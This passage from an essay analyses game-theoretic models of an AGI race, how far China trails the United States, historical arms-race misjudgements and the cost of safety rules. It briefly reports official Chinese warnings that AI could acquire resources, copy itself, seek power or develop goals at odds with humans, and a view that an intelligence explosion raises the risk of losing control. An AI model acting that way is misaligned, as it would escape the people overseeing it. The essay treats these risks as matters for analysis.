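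The same formula can favour waiting. In the basic model, Tan assumes that a rival would deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of safety. Suppose instead that the rival would take a few more months and use them to raise the chance of safe AGI from 0.8 to 0.85. The premium is then negative, and the racing threshold rises from 1.25 to 7.5 if the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and to 63.75 if it is 1,000. The size of the loss therefore matters again. It cancels out exactly only when waiting adds no safety, which is most plausible when two competitors are level and both ready to deploy.

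### Charging the winner or paying the loser

One of Tan's two proposals for changing the payoffs is liability that falls only on the leader. Before deploying, a developer would put money in escrow or issue a catastrophe bond, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The follower pays nothing, so the charge lowers the payoff from leading relative to following.

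In the example with a catastrophe cost of 100, a charge of 100 for an unsafe deployment raises the racing threshold to 26.25 and eliminates the suicide region. Tan recommends a charge of 200 because the catastrophe harms both countries. With that charge, the leader would deploy only if AGI were worth at least 51.25, as would a planner who cared about both countries.

These sums assume that the leader pays only if its AGI proves unsafe. Under the escrow scheme, it would lose its deposit for deploying without a certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Because that loss would be guaranteed, rather than having a 20% chance of happening, a deposit of 40 would deter as much as a charge of 200. Although this makes the scheme look more practical, nobody could post a deposit in proportion to the end of civilisation. Tan accepts this and expects liability to work best for severe disasters that people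 would survive. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold somewhat.

The other remedy is to share the prize. Under a windfall clause, competitors would commit in advance to give others part of their gains if they won. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) had added prize-sharing to an earlier race model. In Tan's model, an equal split removes any reason to deploy first, but smaller shares do surprisingly little. A second prize of 10% raises the racing threshold from 1.25 to about 1.56, and one of 40% raises it to 6.25. Closing the suicide region in the example requires giving the loser 20/41 of the prize, or nearly 49%. It is hard to imagine a winner with a decisive strategic advantage handing over nearly half the prize, or a rival trusting it to do so.

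### Does the rival's speed depend on yours?

Tan attributes the disagreement with RAND to timing. Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, while the preemption model applies once the race is under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. But in RAND's game too, the danger, c, cancels out when the rival is accelerating. With c at 10, a country facing a racer gets 50 by accelerating and 34 by being careful. With c at 1,000, it gets −940 and −956, so accelerating is better by 16 in both cases. Accelerating is therefore the better response to a committed racer in both models, which differ in whether they assume the rival is one.

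A large danger can therefore support restraint when each side's choice depends on the other's, but not when the rival will race regardless and one's own restraint would not change the danger. That last condition comes from the assumption in RAND's game that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Abraham and colleagues list it among the assumptions future work could change.

Let c₁ be the danger if one country accelerates and c₂ the danger if both do. Against a rival that accelerates, a country gets 44 − c₁ by being careful and 60 − c₂ by accelerating, so being careful is better if the second country's acceleration adds more than 16 to the danger. Suppose c₁ is 20 and c₂ is 40. A careful country then gets 24 rather than 20 if its rival accelerates, and 60 rather than 56 if its rival is also careful. Restraint is now the dominant strategy, so it no longer depends on trusting the rival.

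If c₁ is 10 and c₂ is 30, each country wants to do the opposite of the other. It accelerates against a careful rival (66 versus 60) and holds back against a racer (34 versus 30). This is the game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues think it unrealistic for AGI, because in their version it arises only if being careful improves a country's chance of winning. Here it requires only that the second racer adds much more danger than the first. In chicken, a country benefits from convincing its rival that it will race whatever happens, so a reputation for recklessness becomes useful.

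A second racer could add danger by replacing a careful country that might have won. In RAND's payoffs, however, both countries bear the full cost c when one of them accelerates, even if the careful one builds AGI first. If the danger came only from the winner's own haste, a careful country facing a racer would have a 30% chance of preventing it by winning. Care would then be the best reply once 0.3c exceeded 16, which happens when c is above about 53. A country with almost no chance of winning could prevent very little danger this way, so this argument for care is strongest for a country that is level or ahead.

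*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion about firms that choose between racing and pacing. There, the danger depends on how far the leading firm is above the level that safety research has made safe. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. A racing firm advances at speed 1, while safety research advances at a slower speed g. In the simplest case, the chance of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the safe level. There are then three possibilities:

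- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms level with the safe limit both do better by racing than by pacing, even if they can coordinate, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Above the higher cutoff, a leader at the safe limit gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. It gives up some profit growth but avoids all the danger until the rival catches up. The trailing firm can't avoid danger by slowing down, because its speed doesn't affect the danger until it takes the lead.

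Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs and so favours pacing. Secrecy undermines pacing, because a firm that can hide its progress for a time L can get (1 − g)L ahead before its rival responds. When the danger is moderate, firms therefore keep pacing only if they would discover cheating quickly.

### More competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) presented the original formal model of an AI race, which allows any number of teams. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability varies randomly between 0 and μ, so when μ is high, skill matters more than skimping on safety. The teams' enmity e ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's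 success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit cut, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that expression is above 1. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take no risks at all, while five still have a 60% chance of disaster. Sharing the prize would help in this model by lowering e, since losing would matter less.

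Armstrong and colleagues also found that when two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This need not contradict the finding that secrecy makes pacing harder, since the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to what they later learn about each other. Firms that can respond also use information to catch cheats, so the benefit of openness depends on whether firms are exercising any restraint.

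*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, examines how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the danger rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is the same argument as Tan's, but here it applies only when there are enough firms.

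In the model, giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but above the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only a few developers. Firms in the model also have a selfish reason to want regulation, because a rule that slows every firm relieves each of them of the pressure to cut safety. This might explain why AI executives call for rules while investing billions in going faster.

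*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify these effects. In its model, three companies choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, during a period that starts with AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning and ends with AI better than human scientists in every field. When the companies race, they spend a 50% share, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would cut the share to 0.06%, which is close to a halt, stretch the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47%.

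The gap comes from what each company counts when it considers delaying another month. Under the common rule, waiting a month is worthwhile if it cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which compensates for getting the profits later. A racing company requires a cut of about 8.3 points. It adds 0.5 points because it counts only a third of the danger from its own work, and 7.5 because delay gives its rivals a better chance at the commercial prize. Most of the pressure to hurry therefore comes from competition for that prize. If every company published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead and that pressure would disappear. But real companies publish late, keep some research private, and have foreign rivals who would also read what they published.

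These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend 50% on research. The model therefore shows only how strong competition would have to be to make companies go that fast, not that it actually does so. With the strength held fixed, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the contest explains less of the difference.

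In Gan's model, if one of the three companies slows alone to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a rule for everyone would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible commitment by one firm would slow its competitors. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on how large the commercial prize is compared with what every company keeps by surviving, and with a smaller prize they can even speed up.

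### Cautious racing and unequal players

RAND's game offers only two speeds, so it cannot show whether cautious racing would be better than either. We can add a medium speed to the c = 10 example. Suppose each step up in speed gives a 60% chance of beating a rival one step slower, and medium speed creates a danger of only 1. One country's payoffs are then:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is medium | Rival is fast |
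|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 60 | 51 | 34 |
| **Medium** | 67 | 59 | 42 |
| **Fast** | 66 | 58 | 50 |

With two speeds this was a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries raced and got 50. With three, medium speed is a country's best choice if the other country also chooses it, so both can settle there and get 59 each. Both countries racing is still an equilibrium. The result depends on medium speed being much safer than full speed. If medium speed's danger were 3 instead of 1, full speed would again be the best choice whatever the other country did. A two-speed model can therefore make reckless acceleration look unavoidable only because it leaves out medium speed.

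The other models allow intermediate choices, but each restricts them. Armstrong and colleagues let teams vary their safety but not stop. In Gan's model, companies choose one research share for the whole period and can't slow down as the danger grows. Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can pace themselves, but safety research advances at a fixed rate no matter how much of its lead a firm spends on it.

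Most of these models also give the competitors equal positions, but people who are behind seem to behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers playing a simplified AI race chose unsafe development more often when they were losing. They also responded to what their opponent had done earlier, as the repeated game assumes. An experiment with volunteers is limited evidence about governments, but Tan predicts something similar for the end of a race. A country that learns its rival is about to deploy AGI may rush out an unsafe system because it expects to lose everything by waiting. Whether it would lose everything depends on how much power the winner gets.

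## Would the winner dominate, and is the rival really racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish two ways a lead in AI could turn into dominance. AI might reach a decisive level, at which its owner can overpower anyone with weaker systems, even a rival one step behind. Or no single step might be decisive, and dominance might require a wide gap, such as level 30 against a rival's level 15. They think advocates of racing tend to imagine a decisive level, but say it is far from obvious that one exists.

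How fast a competitor should go depends partly on whether dominance comes from reaching a decisive level of capability first or from building a wide lead. If a decisive level exists, a competitor that reaches it two weeks early can win, provided two weeks is long enough to act. Two extra weeks of safety testing could then mean losing the race. If dominance requires a wide lead, being two weeks ahead helps little, so a competitor loses little by spending that time on testing.

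The atomic bomb came about as close to giving one country a decisive advantage as any weapon has. The United States alone had it for four years, from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. That monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin or building its own bomb. The United States had few bombs at first and did not want to start another war to protect its monopoly. AGI may be different because it could help design and produce other weapons, but the example suggests that being first is not enough to dominate without many weapons and a willingness to use them.

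### How a lead can be lost

The quickest way to catch up is to steal the leader's model. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in files that a thief can copy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, on which level 5 means being able to keep out the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to raise them to level 4 or 5.

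Stealing a model doesn't provide the chips to run it. If much of AGI's power comes from running many copies at once, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still be far behind, because it could run only a tenth as many copies. Stolen weights also go out of date, and faster if the leader is improving its models quickly.

Rivals can also copy a leading model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which it can get by paying for access. This makes following easier than leading, especially if bigger training runs bring diminishing returns. But the leader can restrict access. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation and export controls on chips among the reasons why Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

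Even a leader that keeps its model to itself has to put it to use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise Ding and Dafoe (2023), who studied earlier technologies with many uses and concluded that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. AI can design a better drone quickly, but the drones must still be built in large numbers, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

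If AGI's effects spread slowly, the second country to reach it could even be the first to benefit militarily. Suppose the United States reaches AGI seven months before China but needs 30 months to equip its forces with weapons that AGI designs, while China, with more factories, needs 20. China would then have the weapons 27 months after the United States reached AGI, three months before the United States had them. If AI turns into power this way, a country would do better to improve its factories than to speed up its AI research.

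Hacking is the main exception, because software needs no factory. A model that could break into a rival's power grid or military networks would be useful the day it was ready, so a small lead is probably more dangerous in hacking than in other areas.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A rival can avoid domination without catching up if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could take this away with better sensors, sabotage by drones and huge numbers of interceptors.

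Suppose the rival has 300 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, leaving 15. If the leader's defences have a 90% chance of stopping each one, there is still a 79% chance that at least one gets through. To have a 95% chance of stopping all 15, the defences would need about a 99.7% chance of stopping each one. These figures assume that each interception succeeds or fails independently, but a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool many. The leader also couldn't rehearse the attack against the real opponent. While the leader was building interceptors, the rival could build more missiles, hide them better, or plan to fire as soon as it detected an attack.

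An attacker might instead try to disable the rival's command systems, so that the surviving weapons never receive an order to fire. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this, along with better tracking of submarines and missiles, among the ways AI could weaken deterrence. Disabling command systems needs less hardware, but the attacker would have to be just as confident that the attack had worked.

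A winner whose AI was generations ahead of its rival's might dominate. A lead of a few months looks too short, because so much of the work of achieving dominance is physical. However, AI could make nuclear weapons more dangerous long before it made anyone dominant. If a state merely believes that its rival can find and destroy its missiles, it has a reason to keep them ready to launch at short notice and to treat ambiguous signals as an attack. A racer could therefore cause a nuclear crisis without ever gaining the advantage it sought.

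### How a lead can grow

The best argument that a small lead could become a wide gap is that AI will do AI research. AI already helps with this work, but we don't know how much. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, collects two estimates of productivity gains, both self-reported by developers' own staff and other programmers. One is around four times with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the other is around two times. Both reports advise great caution, since people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

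Higher productivity also doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on writing code and half on waiting for experiments. Making the coding four times faster makes the whole project only 1.6 times faster. The leader needs more chips to shorten the wait, so whoever has the most computing power would probably benefit most from AI research by AI.

More recent evidence suggests that AI progress has sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI needs for research are also getting harder to measure. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain,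 2026) examines the results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This means the same lead in time produces a larger gap in loss. A rival seven months behind OpenAI would have had a loss about 0.013 higher at the old rate and 0.091 higher at the new one. But the figures cover only OpenAI. If its rivals sped up as much, they are no further behind in time, and if they sped up more, they are catching up.

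The cause of the sudden drop in 2026 is also disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, OpenAI was mostly making up for lost time, and the curve should soon flatten again. If the cause is AI research done by AI, the curve may keep getting steeper. Results from the next few models should help to settle this.

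Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also cautions in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning. This later stage of training teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, and it produces much of what makes them useful for research, or dangerous.

Measures of finished models also show an acceleration, but an earlier one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence for it in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. On *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. He suspects that training models to reason gave both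 companies the same boost, but that Anthropic got it later. If so, OpenAI's advantage from an important new method lasted only about a year.

A growing lead also won't become dominance unless somebody remains in control of the AI. An intelligence explosion would give a country the largest lead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would also make losing control more likely, because everything would happen faster and with less care.

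### How far behind is China?

The answer depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of capability and expresses the differences between models in months. It has also compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. This comparison is a rough guide to China's position because the strongest open-weight models tend to be Chinese. Froman and McGuire discuss one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In July 2026, McGuire thought it was probably both the best open-weight model and the best Chinese one.

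Stanford University's AI Index, summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), compares the top models' scores directly. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports on British and American government tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) covers its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) describes how that model did in later British tests.

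| Date | Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Best US and Chinese models, overall capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Best closed and open-weight models, overall capability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | Top US and Chinese models, test scores | 2.7% | Caixin Global |
| July 2026 | Top US models and Kimi K3, hacking | 76.2% against 32.2% | Shen |
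| December 2026 | Top closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 11 to 12 points | EconoTimes |
| December 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, attacks on simulated company networks | none | Martin |

Moonshot said that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, but it fell short of them in July's hacking tests. By December, Moonshot's next model had matched Mythos 5, one of the most tightly controlled American systems, at breaking into simulated networks. The tests differed, so we can't calculate how much Moonshot improved. Still, the American lead in hacking, where a small lead seemed most likely to matter, did not last long. Moonshot also published the newer model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can now use it.

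These comparisons may understate the American lead, since they leave out models that companies have not released. OpenAI's loss figures, for instance, include an internal model. The comparisons may also overstate China's progress if Chinese developers train heavily for well-known tests. A fair summary seems to be a lead of four to nine months, well short of the two years Aschenbrenner thought would mean complete dominance. Whether the shorter lead is enough for dominance may depend on whether AI starts improving itself.

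### Is China racing to AGI?

A country can be good at building AI without racing to AGI. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the United States and China as racing to develop more powerful models while worrying about the risks. China is racing in that everyday sense, but the argument for American acceleration depends on the stronger claim that China mainly aims to reach AGI first and would keep going if the United States held back.

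In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found little sign in government policy that China was racing to build AGI. Most of the influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. China's leaders had not made it a national priority, and there was no Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project. When Chinese models began to match Western ones, the government responded with the AI+ Initiative, a programme to spread AI use throughout the economy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country in a real race would be unlikely to let its developers give away their best models or let researchers move freely to foreign laboratories.

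China's current five-year plan has the same emphasis. Yang's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), an article on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, quotes a passage from the plan about using China's data, industry and wide range of applications to deepen "AI+". The passage does not mention AGI. Yang describes AI as a tool of production with no will of its own, and argues that competition is moving from the size of models to their practical use, where China is strong. *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, also says that the two countries have different strategies, and describes China's open models as supporting its industry. The same commission called for an American crash programme in 2024.

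Spending and computing power are harder to interpret. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion, according to the Stanford figures in Caixin Global. DW contrasts the hundreds of billions that American companies have spent with China's "good enough" open models. But China's approach may reflect its limits more than its intentions. Yang admits that China still depends on others for advanced training chips, and a country that couldn't buy enough chips would look much like one that had chosen not to. Yang also counts the Chinese state's ability to concentrate resources on a chosen technology as a strength, which suggests that a change of policy could take effect quickly.

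The evidence for a race comes mostly from developers. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. Their stated aims now sound much like those of American developers, but we can't tell from this whether the Chinese government would fund or block those aims.

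Chinese officials have been writing about the dangers of AI for some time. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern to a safety framework from September 2024, in which the cyberspace regulator's experts would not rule out that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

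In November 2026, *Qiushi* went further and published an essay warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Others read the essay as the journal's own opinion, and it doesn't call for slower development. It also contrasts with Yang's June article, which dismisses talk of AI as a kind of digital life, so the Party evidently allows both views.

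The essay complicates the case that China isn't racing. Part of that case was that Chinese advisers didn't believe in AGI, which is less true now than in 2025. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would race once its leaders understood what was at stake, but someone who believes the essay has reason to be careful as well as to hurry. China's published plans are still about applications. The best reading of the evidence is that some Chinese companies want to build AGI but are short of chips, while the government wants AI in its factories and has not committed to reaching AGI first. A secret programme could exist, but it would need chips that China finds hard to get.

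### Two misjudged rivals

Governments have made expensive mistakes before about whether a rival was racing. In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered how to split the uranium atom. Physicists who had fled to Britain and America feared that Germany would build a bomb. Germany had first-rate scientists, including Werner Heisenberg. It had also taken over uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and stopped selling the ore, which Albert Einstein mentioned in his 1939 letter of warning to President Roosevelt.

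The fear was reasonable, but by 1942 it was out of date. The German army had concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and it handed the research to a civilian body. German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project and employed more than 100,000 people. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing how little Germany had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but nearly everyone else carried on. The United States used the bomb on Japan three months after Germany's surrender.

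By then a different race was beginning. The American programme had started from fear of Germany, but it gave the Soviet Union a motive to build its own bomb, and Stalin ordered a crash programme after Hiroshima. The Soviets also got a design from their spies inside the American project, and their first bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

The "missile gap" was a mistaken belief about the number of Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik two months later. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American officials projected that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

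In September 1961, American intelligence used satellite photographs to lower its estimate of the Soviet force to 10 to 25 launchers, and later evidence suggests that only about four were operational. The United States was well ahead, but it still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles because by then the programme had political support and the Soviet Union might catch up. After his bluff failed, Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for his weakness. The crisis that followed brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

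These cases should make us suspicious of confident claims about a rival's plans, but they don't show that rivals are always weaker than they look. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, and the Soviet Union tested one the next month. American observers have underestimated China too. DW describes China as going from up to five years behind in AI to a few months behind "in what seems like the blink of an eye". Observers can underestimate what a rival can do while overestimating how much it wants to win a particular race.

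### Does one side's speed change the other's?

The case for restraint is stronger if a rival's choice to race depends on one's own, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

The missile build-up fits their view. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said in 1967 that his country had built more than it needed because it was unsure of Soviet plans, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. The German case doesn't fit, because Germany knew little about the Manhattan Project and so American speed had no effect on its decision. The Soviet Union, which knew a great deal about the project, did react. A rival can respond only if it knows what the other side is doing and has the means to act.

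AI developers can see much of each other's work because they sell it. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) reports that by July 2026 Chinese advances had increased the pressure on American companies and on policymakers in Washington. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that Chinese open models had already led American companies, including OpenAI, to change their policies on openness. Chinese officials respond to American models too, though a call for better defences falls short of a race to AGI. The Straits Times reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named American models that could threaten the country's critical infrastructure and called for stronger AI security.

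Attempts to slow a rival can also provoke it. Yang argues that being cut off from foreign technology pushes China to find its own approach to chips and software. US export controls probably hold back Chinese models for now, but they give China a reason to build an industry that Washington could not restrict.

American restraint might automatically slow China down somewhat, because developers that learn from a leader's models have less to learn when the leader stops. If China is seven months behind, it could catch up about seven months into an American pause, or perhaps later if it relies heavily on distillation. After that, it would have to advance without a leader to learn from and with fewer chips. Its government would also have to decide whether to continue. The two historical cases offer little guidance on that decision, because the leader did not slow down in either.

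## Can a competitor stay ahead and still be careful?

A leader can slow down without losing its place if the delay is shorter than its lead. Cautious racing depends on this. A competitor first builds a lead with more chips, money and talent than anyone else. It then slows its rival, chiefly by denying the rival advanced chips and protecting its own models from theft. When its systems become dangerous, it stops to make them safe, and moves on before the rival catches up. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls this last step "burning a lead". He distinguishes it from dropping out of the race, where a developer slows down even though others will overtake it.

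### When to stop

Carlsmith's 2025 model, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply to racing, helps to show when a developer should stop. The developer has to keep its capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built, inside its safety range, and "capability restraint" is the ability to stop before leaving that range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a lamp that melts the slime (safety research) and a weak torch for finding it (testing), but they also have to be able to stand still until the lamp has melted it (restraint).

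Suppose a developer's best system is at level 8, and the developer can safely handle anything up to level 10. The system gains a level every two months, while safety research raises the limit by a level every four. The system reaches the limit after eight months, at level 12. From then on, the developer has to spend half its time waiting, because each new level takes two months to build but four months of safety research. A rival that started six months behind and never waits will catch up a year after that, when the developer has waited for a total of six months. To stay ahead, a leader has to keep its total delay shorter than its initial lead, however it divides up the waiting.

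Carlsmith makes the same point in words, and adds that a lead may provide little time if everyone is racing, even if they are racing only to get a lead that lets them slow down. Nobody knows how much time would be enough because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, we don't know how much work the main technical problems need. A racer is therefore betting that they are fairly easy.

Each developer also has its own limit on the level of capability it can handle safely. The rival may reach level 12 when it can only handle level 9, and the leader's patience won't prevent this unless the leader has shared what it learned or found a way to stop the rival.

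### A six-month lead

Suppose the leader reaches a dangerous level on 1 January, six months before its rival would, and stops for three months of safety work. How much of its lead remains when it moves on, on 1 April, depends on the rival:

| What happens to the rival | When it reaches the same level | Leader's position on 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| It carries on as before | 1 July | 3 months ahead |
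| It trains on the leader's answers and saves two months | 1 May | 1 month ahead |
| It steals the model on 1 March | 1 March | 1 month behind |
| It has too few chips and moves at half speed | 1 January, a year later | 9 months ahead |

The theft case assumes that the rival has the chips to run the model and does no safety work of its own. The theft would have left the two level if the leader had kept going, but the leader stopped, so it falls behind. A careful leader therefore needs good security before it stops, and AI companies can't yet keep out a determined state. The last row shows why advocates of cautious racing care so much about chips. Halving the rival's speed turns a six-month lead into a year.

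### How long could the American lead be?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents two scenarios. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls, stops Chinese developers from distilling American models, and promotes American AI at home and abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Washington does none of this. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts AI faster at home and sells cheap systems around the world.

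The forecast assumes that computing power determines who leads. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic doesn't expect clever algorithms to make up the difference, because developers find them by running experiments, which also need chips. In its view, Chinese developers have kept up by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres, and using thousands of fake accounts to copy American models. Prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. American law restricts the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

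Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that stop others copying its models, so its forecast needs an independent check. The long lead also depends on the US government closing all of these routes, and closing one might just push Chinese developers towards the others.

The scenarios don't show developers using their lead to be more careful. Anthropic argues that in a close race companies will test models less before releasing them, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. That is a good reason to want a longer lead, but it doesn't follow that anyone would use one for safety. The favourable scenario doesn't include a pause or specify a level of danger at which a developer would stop. In that scenario, the lead mainly gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI.

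In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes in more detail what those rules could be. He wants democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He also wants independent testers to examine powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He thinks stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, but he doesn't want us to "get ahead of ourselves".

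### What does safety cost in speed?

The late 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety laws then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training a model. These laws, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. The tests themselves might cost $25 million, or 0.1% of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies thought the full cost, including staff and delay, would be about ten times that. The next demands, for outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

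The post gives the United States ten times China's computing power, so making each training run 2% more expensive would cut the advantage to about 9.8 times. It also estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one or two years. On that basis the safety rules would cost three to six days. The same conversion gives a rough idea of how much chip policy matters, using projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026:

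| Policy | American advantage | Worth in time |
|---|---|---|
| No chip smuggling | 31 times | 18–36 months |
| Smuggling continues | 10 times | 12–24 months |
| Open sales of advanced chips | 1.7 times | 3–6 months |

Someone who opposes safety rules because of competition with China, but wants to sell China advanced chips, is therefore worrying about the wrong policy. Some safety rules might also lengthen the US lead. SB 53 requires developers to report how they protect their models from theft, and tracking the location of chips would make them harder to smuggle.

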